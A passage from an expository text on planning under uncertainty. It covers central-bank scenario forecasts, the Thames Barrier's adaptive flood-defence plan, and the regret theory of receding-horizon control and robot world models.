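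The Bank's forecast used to represent the best collective judgement of the committee that sets the rate, but it is now a baseline that a majority of members consider reasonable. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios beside it, one in which uncertainty weakened spending and one in which inflation lasted longer. Its November 2026 report again has a baseline and two alternatives.

The Bank of Canada went further in April 2025, when nobody knew what tariffs the United States would impose. It published two scenarios instead of a central forecast. In one, negotiators removed most of the tariffs, and in the other a long trade war caused a recession in Canada. The Bank returned to a central forecast that October.

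A committee can use scenarios to look for a robust choice, by checking whether a proposed rate would be acceptable in each one. Scenarios can also prepare the committee to change its mind. In August 2022, the Bank of England assumed in its central forecast that energy prices would stay high, but it also looked at a scenario in which they fell as financial markets expected. By November, it had switched its central forecast to the prices that markets expected.

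One drawback of scenarios is that they are hard to score. If the Bank forecasts inflation of 2% and it reaches 10%, everyone can see the error, but a scenario with no probability attached cannot be wrong in the same way. Publishing a rate path for each scenario might also raise the extra return that investors demand for holding UK assets, the economist Tomasz Wieladek warned in one of the responses to the review that Aikman and Barwell collected in *The Bernanke Review*.

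The Fed is now considering how much to say about the future. Since 2012 it has published the dot plot, a chart of the interest rate each official thinks appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, declined to add a dot in June and set up a task force to review the Fed's communications (Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). The Fed also dropped forward guidance from its statement that month, as Daly (2026) reported in *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*. Warsh has long argued that forward guidance ties officials to a rate path even after the data have changed.

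The June projections show how fast such forecasts can go out of date. In March, officials expected inflation of 2.7% at the end of the year. By June, after a war with Iran had pushed up oil prices, they expected 3.6%, and half of those who submitted a dot thought the Fed would have to raise its rate in 2026. Other officials still defend the dots because they think openness helps investors understand the Fed and so makes its policy more effective.

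Jon Hilsenrath, a visiting scholar at Duke University, has proposed a compromise, according to 金融界's *美联储审视点阵图，学者建议改用12个月滚动预测* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The Fed would keep publishing forecasts, but always for 12 months ahead instead of for the end of the year. Hilsenrath argues that year-end forecasts start to look like promises by September, and that officials then bunch policy changes into the last months of the year. About two-thirds of the 39 major turning points in Fed policy since 2007 came in those months. If the Fed's forecasts lose skill as quickly as the Bank of England's, a fixed lead time of 12 months would also keep them short enough to have some skill.

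## The Thames Estuary and flood defences for an unknown sea level

A central bank can correct a wrong interest rate at its next meeting, usually within two months, but a city may need decades to correct a mistake in its flood defences, because a large barrier takes that long to plan and build. Nobody can forecast the sea level the barrier will face, and experts disagree about the probabilities.

London relies on the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich. Operators raise the gates when they expect an unusually high tide or a storm surge from the North Sea. They need a forecast only for the next day or so, and weather forecasts are good well beyond that. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the barrier protects central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Along with 330 km of walls and embankments,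 it helps protect 1.42 million people.

The government built the Thames Barrier in response to the North Sea flood of 1953. Planners chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974 and the Queen opened the barrier in 1984, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026). Engineers designed it to last until 2030, but the Environment Agency, which runs it, later concluded that it could last until 2070. The agency has to decide what will replace it and when.

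### Why nobody can give the odds

The UK's official 2018 climate projections put the rise in London's sea level by 2100 at 0.29 to 0.70 metres if the world cuts emissions quickly, and 0.53 to 1.15 metres if emissions stay high. These ranges reflect differences between climate models. They don't account for how likely each emissions path is, and the models still represent ice sheet loss poorly.

Sea-level projections are much more uncertain further ahead. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports on a study led by the Met Office, the UK's weather service, and the University of Bristol. The study projects that the sea around Britain will rise 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. But in its "reasonable worst-case scenario", ice sheets become unstable and the sea rises more than 15 metres by 2300.

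Planners on the Thames face deep uncertainty about sea level. When the Environment Agency drew up its plan for the estuary, it estimated that extreme water levels would most likely rise 0.9 metres by 2100. Reeder and Ranger report in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that the worst case was originally a deliberately pessimistic 4.2 metres, which scientists later revised to 2.7. A barrier built for 0.9 metres might need replacing early, while one built for 4.2 metres could waste billions of pounds.

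### Planning by water level

The agency's project, Thames Estuary 2100, began in 2002 and produced a plan that the government approved in 2012. Using a method called adaptive pathways, the planners worked out how far the water could rise before each defence stopped giving enough protection, then listed what could replace or improve it at that point. The table shows one route through these options, with the measures that would follow if the water rose further.

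| Rise in extreme water level | Response |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Turn the barrier's gates past their normal position to hold back higher water, and restore high walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier itself and raise the walls downstream |
| About 2.3 metres | An improved barrier reaches its limit |
| Up to 4.2 metres | Build a barrage, a permanent dam with locks for ships |
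| About 5 metres | Londoners may have to abandon some areas |

Other routes use land beside the river to store flood water or add a new barrier further downstream. The routes are almost the same until the water has risen about 50 cm, and planners can still switch between them cheaply after that. If the sea rises faster than expected, each step comes sooner but the order stays the same.

The planners then had to decide when to start each step. Let X be the rise at which the present defence stops working, L the lead time for building its replacement, and r the rate at which the water rises. Work has to start when the rise reaches

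X − r × L.

Suppose the barrier will need replacing after another 60 cm of sea level rise and a new one takes 30 years. If the water rises by 10 mm a year, work has to begin when it has risen 30 cm. At 15 mm a year, work has to begin at 15 cm. At 20 mm a year, it has to begin immediately.

The formula requires a forecast of how fast the sea will rise over the next 30 years, but not of its level in 2100. The 30-year forecast is much easier, because the sea responds slowly to warming and projections for low and high emissions differ little before about 2050. Similarly, the operators of Lake Mendocino hold only as much extra water as they can release within the period that can be forecast well.

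Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed the method further in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), using the Dutch part of the Rhine delta as their example. They give each measure a sell-by date, when it stops meeting the plan's goals. A wall that can withstand 60 cm of sea-level rise from 2020 would reach its sell-by date in 2060 if the sea rose 15 mm a year, and in 2080 if it rose 10 mm a year.

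Planners then draw all the possible sequences of measures as a map, which looks like a metro map with stations where one line ends and others begin. The map helps them spot a measure that is cheap today but leaves no further options. For the sequence they prefer, they list what to monitor, the values that should prompt action, and anything they need to do now to keep the other sequences possible.

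### What the monitors can detect

The Thames plan has ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the barrier's operations, people and property at risk, erosion, habitat, the river's social and commercial value, and attitudes to flood risk. The agency reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten.

Its 2021 review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 1.4 mm a year on average between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. Even at the faster rate, the sea would rise only another 30 cm or so between 2018 and 2100. The 0.9 metre figure therefore depends on a large further acceleration, which planners cannot yet see in the tide gauge records.

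They may also be slow to see it when it comes. Suppose that yearly sea level typically departs from its trend by σ = 30 mm because of winds and other weather. The standard error of a trend fitted to n years of data is then roughly

σ × √12 ÷ n^1.5,

which is 3.3 mm a year after 10 years, 1.2 after 20 and 0.6 after 30. A decade of measurements could not reliably distinguish a rise of 4 mm a year from one of 7. If planners waited until the measurements settled the matter, they could lose most of the time they needed for building.

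The agency therefore sets its deadlines from projections as well as measurements. Its 2021 review used the highest sea-level scenario in the 2018 projections, which makes a late start less likely. Most of the forecasts it relies on cover a few decades, and the planners can revise them at each review.

### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the American research organisation RAND, proposed another way to plan under deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners usually try to agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan. In robust decision-making, they start with a plan and use a computer to test it against thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and test it again.

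The timing of a new Thames barrier makes a simple example. Suppose the agency plans to choose an option in 2040 and then build it. London might need the new barrier in any year N from 2050 to 2090, and the work might take L = 15 to 35 years. The plan fails if

2040 + L > N.

If a computer draws futures evenly from both ranges, the plan fails in about 38% of them. In every failure, London needs the barrier before 2075. The agency could buy land and get permissions before it chooses, so that the remaining work takes ten years less. That would reduce the failures to about 14%. If it also chose in 2030, they would fall to under 2%.

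The percentages depend on the ranges and on drawing evenly from them, so they are not probabilities. They are useful for showing which conditions make the plan fail and which repairs help. The agency may have wasted some of the money it spent on early preparations if the old barrier lasts until 2090.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied the method to economic growth and pollution over the coming century. Strategies fixed in advance did badly in some futures. A strategy with strict environmental goals, which governments could relax if costs grew too high, did acceptably in many more.

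### Choosing by regret

Planners can compare plans without probabilities by using regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best choice in hindsight. Suppose a city can build a large barrier now, build a small one now, or reserve land and decide later. The table gives illustrative costs, with the regret in brackets.

| Choice | Low sea level | Middle | High | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
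| Build large now | 20 (18) | 20 (12) | 20 (0) | 18 |
| Build small now | 8 (6) | 8 (0) | 30 (10) | 10 |
| Keep land and decide later | 2 (0) | 10 (2) | 24 (4) | 4 |

If the sea stays low, the best choice costs 2, so a city that built the large barrier has a regret of 18. The minimax-regret rule is to pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest, which here is to keep the land. A planner who looked only at the highest possible cost, as a central bank does when it guards against the worst case, would build the large barrier, because it never costs more than 20. A planner who compares regrets also considers the money saved if the sea stays low. Keeping the land has option value, as delaying a hurricane evacuation does.

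Critics object that the rule ignores probabilities even when people know something about them. If everyone were 90% sure of the middle future and split the rest evenly, building small would cost 9.1 on average and keeping the land 10.3. Someone following the rule would still keep the land.

The answer can also depend on which futures the planner lists. The planner might add one in which the sea rises so fast that a late barrier comes after a disastrous flood. If the costs in that future are 25 for building large, 60 for building small and 50 for keeping the land, the largest regrets become 18, 35 and 25. The rule now favours the large barrier, however unlikely the new future is. Adding an option can also change the ranking, even if nobody chooses it, because it may set a new lowest cost in one of the futures.

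Planners can answer much of this objection by working out how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. In the original table, building small does better on average than keeping the land only if the middle future has a probability above 75%, and building large does better only if the high future has a probability of at least 71%. People who disagree about the odds may still agree that neither future is that likely.

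The same check works for the disastrous future. If the other three futures are equally likely, building large has a better average outcome than keeping the land only when the disaster's probability is above 24%. Planners still have to argue about which futures to include and how bad each outcome would be, but they can check whether their disagreements would change the choice.

When scientists cut the worst case from 4.2 metres to 2.7, the Thames planners did not change their near-term recommendations, according to Reeder and Ranger. This was easier because London already had a very high standard of protection, so planners could gain time cheaply by raising existing walls. The city also has so much to protect that even the cheapest option they considered, doing the minimum, returned an estimated £88 for every £1 spent. A town with no sea wall would take a much greater risk by waiting.

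### How the plan changed by 2023

The agency published its first full update in 2023. It kept the planned heights of the defences but changed several dates.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's successor | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the successor working | 2070 | 2070 |
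| Raise upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream deadline moved because of how often the barrier has to close. Operators close it when the water is likely to overtop the walls upstream. As the sea rises, ordinary high tides start to reach that level too, so closures increase much faster than the sea level. Engineers need time between closures for maintenance, and the agency has set a limit of 50 a year on average. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open for more tides.

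Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes how they estimated when closures would reach the limit. Their model simulates many possible futures, with different sea levels, storm surges, river flows and improvements in forecasting. It also includes multi-year tidal cycles, which make high tides higher in some years than in others. Based on the results and newer climate data, the agency brought the deadline forward by 15 years.

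The deadline for choosing the barrier's successor moved for a different reason. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency needed more time for planning and approval before construction. The successor still has to be working by 2070, so the agency did not expect the old barrier to fail any sooner. The original plan left 20 years between the decision and that date, and the new one leaves 30.

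The planners underestimated L in the trigger formula, although they had a precedent for allowing 30 years from the start. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper about the project, notes that the first barrier and the accompanying improvements took 30 years to plan and build.

The update also gave some support to the decision to wait. The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, near Dartford. By 2023 there were seven options, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes four of them as very similar in their balance of costs and benefits: the two favoured in 2012, a new barrier further downstream at Gravesend Reach, and an upgrade combined with storing flood water on marshes. The storage option needs more reliable flood forecasts than the agency has now.

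The other three options have a second set of gates, and locks for ships. The agency cannot justify their cost on current projections, but expects London to need a barrier of that kind by 2120 whichever option it chooses.

Keeping all the options open gets harder over time, because demand for land along the estuary is high and the agency needs rights to the sites for every option until it chooses one. It has marked out areas of 4 km² at Long Reach and 7 km² at Gravesend, but its plan for securing the land is not due until 2030. If developers build on a site before the agency secures it, the agency loses that option.

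### Whether the triggers came too late

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior Environment Agency officials thought the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* reports that the officials said the gates were wearing out faster because operators had used them more than expected. They put the cost of a replacement at £20 billion or more, up from earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion, and expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. Construction could take up to 30 years.

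The Environment Agency's published date was still 2070, and it told the newspaper that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. That month it also published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The officials' estimate had become public through the newspaper but was not yet part of the agency's plan.

If the officials are right, a decision in 2040 would be too late. A barrier that takes 30 years needs a decision by 2030 to be working by 2060. To be working by 2050, it needed a decision in 2020, before the agency had finished its first full review.

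Defenders of the plan can point out that officials found the problem at least 24 years before the earliest date the barrier might need replacing, and that under a fixed plan to replace it in 2070, nobody might have checked for it. The agency has not spent billions on a barrier of the wrong size or in the wrong place. It also had a limit on closures, a model of when the barrier would reach that limit, and a list of options.

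But the warning came from wear on the gates, and the planners had tracked both closures and the condition of the defences from the start. Closures are a noisy indicator, though. The Thames Barrier's designers expected two or three closures a year. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* lists 4 in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 88 from 2010 until the article appeared. Operators closed the barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14.

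That winter's closures are weak evidence about sea level, however. Of the 43 closures by 18 February, 38 were to control river floods after heavy rain and five were for tides, according to Carbon Brief. An official watching the yearly count could reasonably have blamed the weather. But a closure for a river flood wears the gates as much as a closure for a tide. Closures for river floods should therefore count towards an indicator of the barrier's remaining life but not towards an indicator of sea level.

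If the forecast of 50 closures a year by 2035 refers to the average, it also conflicts with the agency's timetable, because the barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the upstream walls are due to be raised. Some officials doubt that the agency can meet even the 2050 deadline, because it would have to work with so many landowners.

The Environment Agency is trying to slow the wear on the Thames Barrier. Its *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* includes a plan to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods from 2035, once communities in west London have other protection. The agency also aims to improve its tidal forecasts by 2030, so that operators make fewer precautionary closures. By reducing wear, better forecasts would give planners more time to decide on defences for the next century.

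The record so far suggests that the method worked well for sea level, the uncertainty it was designed for, because the agency could change the dates without redesigning the defences. It worked less well for the lead time and the life of the old barrier. The planners treated both as roughly known, and both turned out worse than assumed. In the formula, a longer lead time L brings the trigger forward just as a faster rise does, and a barrier that wears out early may need replacing before the sea reaches the trigger.

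A trigger is also useful only if someone funds the action it calls for. The agency had promised an investment strategy by 2025 that would include ways to fund a new barrier. In August 2026, according to Rosanes, it was still exploring how to pay for the upgrades. It intends to start the next full update of the plan by 2030. If a barrier takes 30 years to build, the agency would also have to choose it by 2030 to have it working by 2060.

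## Controllers and robots that replan at every step

The Environment Agency updates its plan for the Thames every ten years, whereas the software that steers a robot arm may make a new plan ten times a second, each covering perhaps only the next second or two. This method is called receding-horizon control or model predictive control. Engineers use it in chemical plants, power systems, driverless cars and the cooling of data centres, and the daily replanning at Lake Mendocino is a slow form of it. A chemical plant's controller avoids the commitment problem that central banks face, because the plant does not change its behaviour in anticipation of the controller's next move.

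Because these controllers make the same kind of decision thousands of times, researchers can measure, and in simple cases prove, how far ahead a controller needs to plan and how much bad forecasts worsen its performance.

### Plan several steps, take one

A receding-horizon controller needs a model of the system, a cost for each step, and a planning horizon of k steps. At every step it does the following:

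1. Measure the current state and collect the latest forecasts.
2. Search for the sequence of k actions with the lowest total cost according to the model, including a terminal cost for the state in which the sequence ends.
3. Carry out the first action only.
4. Discard the rest of the sequence and start again at the next step.

The terminal cost represents everything that will happen after the planning horizon. Without it, the controller ignores whatever happens after step k, so it may leave the system in a terrible state at the end of the plan. A chess program that searches ten moves ahead similarly has to judge whether the position it reaches is good or bad.

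A small example shows how this works. Let x be how far a tank's temperature has drifted from its target. If nobody intervenes, the drift grows by 20% a step. The controller can heat or cool by an amount u, and outside disturbances add w:

next x = 1.2x + u + w.

Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², where x is the drift and u is the control effort. Suppose for now that there are no disturbances and that the controller looks one step ahead with no terminal penalty. Its action can't change the present x, and any action adds to the penalty, so it does nothing. The same happens at every later step, and the drift grows forever.

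Now add a terminal cost of P × (next x)². The controller minimises

x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)²,

and the best action is u = −1.2P ÷ (1 + P) × x. If P is to represent the cost of all future steps correctly, the minimum of this expression must itself equal Px². That requires

P = 1 + 1.44P ÷ (1 + P),

which gives P ≈ 1.95. The best action is then −0.79x, and each step multiplies the drift by 1.2 − 0.79 ≈ 0.41. This number is the closed-loop factor. With the right terminal cost, a controller that looks one step ahead does as well as one that plans forever.

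A longer horizon can make up for a missing terminal cost. With no terminal cost and a two-step horizon, the closed-loop factor is 0.6 and the total cost is 9% above the minimum. With three steps, the total cost is only 0.2% above the minimum.

### How much a distant forecast is worth

Now bring the disturbances back, and suppose the controller has forecasts of them. The best action, from a formula that Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) derive in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, is

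u = −0.79x − 0.66 × (w₀ + 0.41w₁ + 0.41²w₂ + …),

where w₀ is the disturbance about to arrive and wᵢ is the one i steps later. The weights on the forecasts are 0.66, 0.27, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.007. If the forecast shows a disturbance of 10 arriving five steps from now, the controller changes today's action by only 0.07. Preparing earlier would achieve little, because the controlled system loses 59% of any change in x at every step, and most of the preparation would be gone before the disturbance arrived.

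Suppose the disturbances are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A controller without forecasts then has an average loss of 1.95 per step, compared with 0.41 for one with perfect foresight. The difference, 1.55, is the regret per step. An accurate forecast of the disturbance about to arrive cuts the regret to 0.26, and each further accurate forecast divides it by about six.

Real forecast errors grow with lead time. If they grow by a factor g per step, their effect on today's action changes by a factor of 0.41g per step. At g = 1.5 this factor is 0.61, so errors in more distant forecasts affect the action less. At g = 3 it is 1.22, so errors in the most distant forecast affect the action most. At g ≈ 2.5, errors at every lead time have about the same effect.

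The table shows the regret per step when the forecast of the next disturbance has a typical error of 0.1 and the errors at different lead times are independent. Where the controller uses no forecast, it assumes the average disturbance of 0.

| Forecasts used | Accurate forecasts | Errors grow ×1.5 per step | Errors grow ×3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.546 | 1.546 | 1.546 |
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
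| 2 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 1.375 |

When errors triple with each step, the typical errors for the first four steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.7. Always predicting the average gives a typical error of 1, so only the first three forecasts have skill, and using those three gives the lowest regret. With ten forecasts, the controller does almost as badly as with none. In this example, the best planning horizon therefore equals the prediction horizon.

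When errors grow by 1.5, the seventh forecast is the first without skill, but using it does almost no harm because its weight is so small. A controller can safely use forecasts that have lost skill if the effects of disturbances fade faster than its forecast errors grow.

The last column overstates the harm from chaos, because the error variance of a chaotic forecast stops growing at twice the natural variance. With that limit, the regret from using ten forecasts is 0.075, about 10% above the best value. Distant forecasts do serious harm only if their errors keep growing or the controller is slow to steady the system. If the closed-loop factor were 0.95, a forecast ten steps ahead would still have 60% of the weight of the nearest one.

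The harm also comes from using the forecasts without adjusting for their declining skill. A controller that shrinks each forecast towards the base rate as forecast skill declines does no worse when it plans further ahead.

### What the theory guarantees

Yu and colleagues proved that the pattern in the accurate-forecast column holds for a large class of systems, in which the next state is a linear function of the present one and the costs are squares. Over a task of T steps with k accurate forecasts, the controller's total regret is at most proportional to

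λ²ᵏ × T + 1,

where λ is a number below 1 that reflects how quickly the controlled system forgets a disturbance. The forecasts needed to keep total regret constant therefore grow only with the logarithm of T. In the tank example, a task ten times as long needs only one or two more forecasts.

The result holds even if an opponent chooses the disturbances to do as much harm as possible. In the worst case, no other method can do as well with substantially fewer forecasts. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, a controller followed a figure-of-eight path for 200 steps, and its regret fell exponentially as it received more forecasts.

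The standard controller assumes disturbances beyond its forecasts will be zero. This is right if disturbances are independent and average zero, but not if near-term disturbances help predict later ones. Suppose a wind will blow steadily from either the left or the right for the whole task. One accurate observation shows its direction, and the best controller uses that for every later step, while the standard one ignores it beyond its horizon. Yu and colleagues found that the standard controller still comes close to the best one, and that the gap shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows.

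*On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021) covers the case where forecasts can be wrong. Its bound on regret has one part that shrinks exponentially as the forecast window grows and another that grows with the forecast errors. Errors in distant forecasts count exponentially less than errors in near ones. Zhang, Li and Li recommend a long window when disturbances are large and forecasts are roughly right, and a short one when disturbances are mild and forecasts are poor.

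Many decisions don't fit a linear model. A Markov decision process is a more general description, in which each action changes the probabilities of moving to different states. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024) study processes whose probabilities and rewards change over time in *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information*. With accurate forecasts for k steps, the regret is at most

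T × D × γ^(k/J), with k/J rounded down,

where D measures how long it takes to reach the best state. J is a number of steps within which any two starting points have some chance of leading to the same state, and γ is below 1 and falls as that chance rises. Every additional J steps of forecast multiply the bound by γ. With imperfect forecasts, regret stays under control as long as the error grows more slowly than exponentially with lead time. Exponential growth, as in a chaotic system, is safe only if it is slower than the rate at which the process forgets, as in the tank example.

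They tested the method on a simulated queue with three servers, one of them a hundred times faster than the slowest. With forecasts of eight or more steps, it beat both a rule that sends each job to the fastest free server and one that uses the slower servers only when the queue is long. When the variance of the forecast error rose to 40 times its initial value across a ten-step window, regret only doubled.

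The guarantee assumes that any two starting points can lead to the same state, whatever the agent does, so the effects of every mistake fade. A choice that cannot be undone breaks this assumption, and in some problems regret then grows in proportion to T however far ahead the agent can see. Missing an evacuation or developing a barrier site cannot be undone, so these results don't apply to several of the decisions in earlier sections.

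### Why a worse model calls for a shorter horizon

Most controllers have to use an imperfect model as well as imperfect forecasts. *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended the regret bounds to this case and to nonlinear systems with limits on the state and the actions. If the controller mispredicts only the disturbances, the bounds hold for errors of any size. If it also mispredicts how the system works or what each state costs, the errors have to be small.

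Nguyen (2025) tested this theory in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control*, using a simulated system with two state variables over 100 steps. He compared planning horizons from 10 to 100 steps, in increments of 10, and added random errors to the forecasts. With small errors, longer horizons generally did better. When the errors in the disturbance forecasts were largest, a horizon of 20 gave the lowest regret. A horizon of 10 was too short at every error level. Each average comes from five runs, so the ranking at the highest noise may be partly luck. When the errors also affected the model and the costs, the controller became unstable once the errors passed a fairly low threshold.

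Nguyen also had a neural network learn the system and tested the controller at different stages of training. After 50 training steps, regret was 27 with a horizon of 10 and 35 with a horizon of 100. After 50,000 steps, it was 36 with a horizon of 10 but less than 0.1 with a horizon of 50 or more. A controller that is still learning should therefore plan further ahead as its model improves.

The best horizon also depends on the terminal cost. With each extra step, the controller relies more on its model and less on the terminal cost, and either may be wrong. In *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*, Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023) derive a bound which suggests that in many cases the best horizon is either one step or as long as possible, depending on whether the model or the terminal cost has the larger error. Where a long horizon is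 better, it usually needs to be only a little longer than the time the controller takes to steer the system to any chosen state. For a controller that learns its model as it goes, they recommend a horizon that grows with the logarithm of time. These results come from an upper bound on the cost, so the best horizon for a particular system could lie between one step and the longest possible.

An agent can give later rewards less weight instead of cutting off its plan after k steps. A discount factor γ multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γⁱ, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to an effective horizon of about 1 ÷ (1 − γ) = 100 steps. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis found that an agent with a poor model should often plan with a lower discount factor than its true one, which describes how much it actually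 values later rewards.

In their setting, the agent tries every action in every state n times, estimates a model from the results, and then plans as if the model were exact. Let N be the effective horizon it plans with and N* the true one. Their bound on the loss is then proportional to

(N* − N) + 2cN².

The first term is the cost of being short-sighted. The second is the cost of trusting a bad model, where c measures the statistical error in the model and shrinks with the square root of n. If c is treated as fixed, the bound is lowest at

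N = 1 ÷ (4c),

or at N* if that is smaller. Take an agent whose true discount factor is 0.99, so N* is 100. If c is 0.01, it should plan with N = 25, which is a discount factor of 0.96. With four times as much data, c halves and the best N doubles to 50. Once c is 0.0025 or less, the agent should use its true discount factor.

The reason is similar to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible curve drawn through a few points follows their random errors. With a discount factor of zero, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. As the factor rises, more policies could be the best one, depending on what the model predicts. The agent chooses the policy that looks best in its model, so with more candidates it is more likely to choose one that looks good only because of the model's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues confirmed in small, randomly generated problems that the best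 discount factor rises with the amount of data.

A lower discount factor also has a drawback, because it shrinks every distant reward, including those the agent can predict with confidence. At 0.96, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for under 2% of its value, compared with 37% at 0.99. For example, uncertainty about next month's weather is no reason to ignore a pension that starts on a fixed date.

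### Robots that plan with world models

Robots usually have no equations for the objects they handle. A robot can instead use a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict the results of an agent's actions. To plan, the robot's software proposes many sequences of actions and uses the model to predict where each would lead. A rollout is a chain of these predictions in which each one becomes the input for the next.

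In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) compared planning once with replanning at every step. They used 16 simulated robot-arm tasks that an expert controller finishes in 16 to 53 steps. The software scored each sequence of actions by how close its predicted states came to a picture of the finished task. In some runs, it received only the starting position and planned all the steps from its own predictions. In others, it carried out one step, observed the result and planned again. The table shows the share of 320 attempts that succeeded.

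| Rollout | Without feedback | Replanning at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps, six times the computation | 36% | 52% |
| 30 steps, same computation as 5 steps | – | 47% |
| 5 steps, with a subgoal five steps ahead | – | 76% |

Replanning added 7 points with five-step rollouts and 16 points with thirty-step ones. Feedback corrects the robot's estimate of where it is, but it doesn't help the robot find the way to a goal beyond the end of every rollout. Lengthening the rollout helped more than adding feedback, even though prediction errors had more steps to build up.

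Better prediction would not have solved the problem either. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, success was 92% for a target five steps ahead. Success fell to 41% for a target twenty steps ahead with the rollout still at five steps, compared with 40% for the learned model. A network 81 times larger predicted better but could not guide the robot any further ahead.

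The problem is that the score used as the terminal cost measures how similar a state looks to the goal, which is a poor guide to how much work remains. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the goal to grasp an object, and a five-step rollout covers only the move away. The tank controller with a one-step horizon and no terminal cost failed for the same reason. Subgoals help because they give the planner a useful state to reach within the rollout. But the subgoals here came from an expert's recording of the same attempt, which a robot working alone wouldn't have.

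One alternative is to train a network to estimate the total future reward from any state and use that estimate as the terminal value. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that adds the predicted rewards over a short rollout to the estimated value of the last state. Its model is structured like the equations of mechanics so that repeated predictions drift less. Over its short planning horizons, its prediction error was 45% of that of TD-MPC2, a well-known planner with a learned value estimate. It ranked first on four of six simulated control tasks and second on the other two. The learned value can be wrong, though, and according to Shi and colleagues' analysis, a bad terminal value is a reason to use a longer rollout.

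A world model can also choose among another system's proposals. Alrasheed and colleagues combined theirs with a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. The network proposed eight sequences at each step, and the world model chose the one that came closest to a nearby subgoal. The success rate rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, it stayed near zero because none of the proposals was good.

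All these results come from simulation. On recordings of a real robot arm, Alrasheed and colleagues' models reliably picked out the recorded actions only for targets up to five steps ahead.

### When to make a new plan

Planning at every step takes a lot of computation because a large network has to evaluate hundreds of sequences each time. A robot could save some of it by carrying out several steps of a plan before replanning, but the risk depends on how quickly small deviations grow. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.5, six steps multiply it by about 11.

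Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *AdaReP*. They show that the penalty for reusing a plan for a fixed number of steps can grow exponentially with that number, just as errors do in a chaotic forecast. Their method instead replans when the robot has drifted too far from what the plan predicted. The permitted drift is

ε = ε₀ × exp(−a × recent drift) × exp(−b × sensitivity),

where the sensitivity is how much the state has recently changed per unit of action, and ε₀, a and b are settings. When a robot opens a door by pushing near the hinge, a small movement of the hand swings the door a long way, so the method allows less drift there and replans more often. Near the handle, the same plan can last longer.

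Cheng and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm that opened a door and moved a T-shaped block. The arm succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts, compared with 34 when it replanned at every step, and used the model over 80% less. The difference in successes is well within chance. In simulations, model use fell by 35% to 59%. The reduction was smaller when the camera images were noisy, because the software treated the noise as drift and replanned unnecessarily.

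These tests do not show that the saving comes from choosing the right moment to replan. A robot might do as well with fewer plans made at any sensible times. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, using a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. They trained the model ten times from different random starts and tested each version on the same 64 tasks.

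Replanning at every step solved 33.7 tasks on average, and replanning every four steps solved 16.8, but the robot that replanned at every step also did four times as much searching. When the four-step robot used the same total computation, by refining each plan through eight rounds of search instead of two, it solved 34.2. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the uncertainty allows a difference of about six tasks in either direction. Using the extra computation to try more candidate sequences, with the number of rounds unchanged, raised the four-step robot's score only to 23.5.

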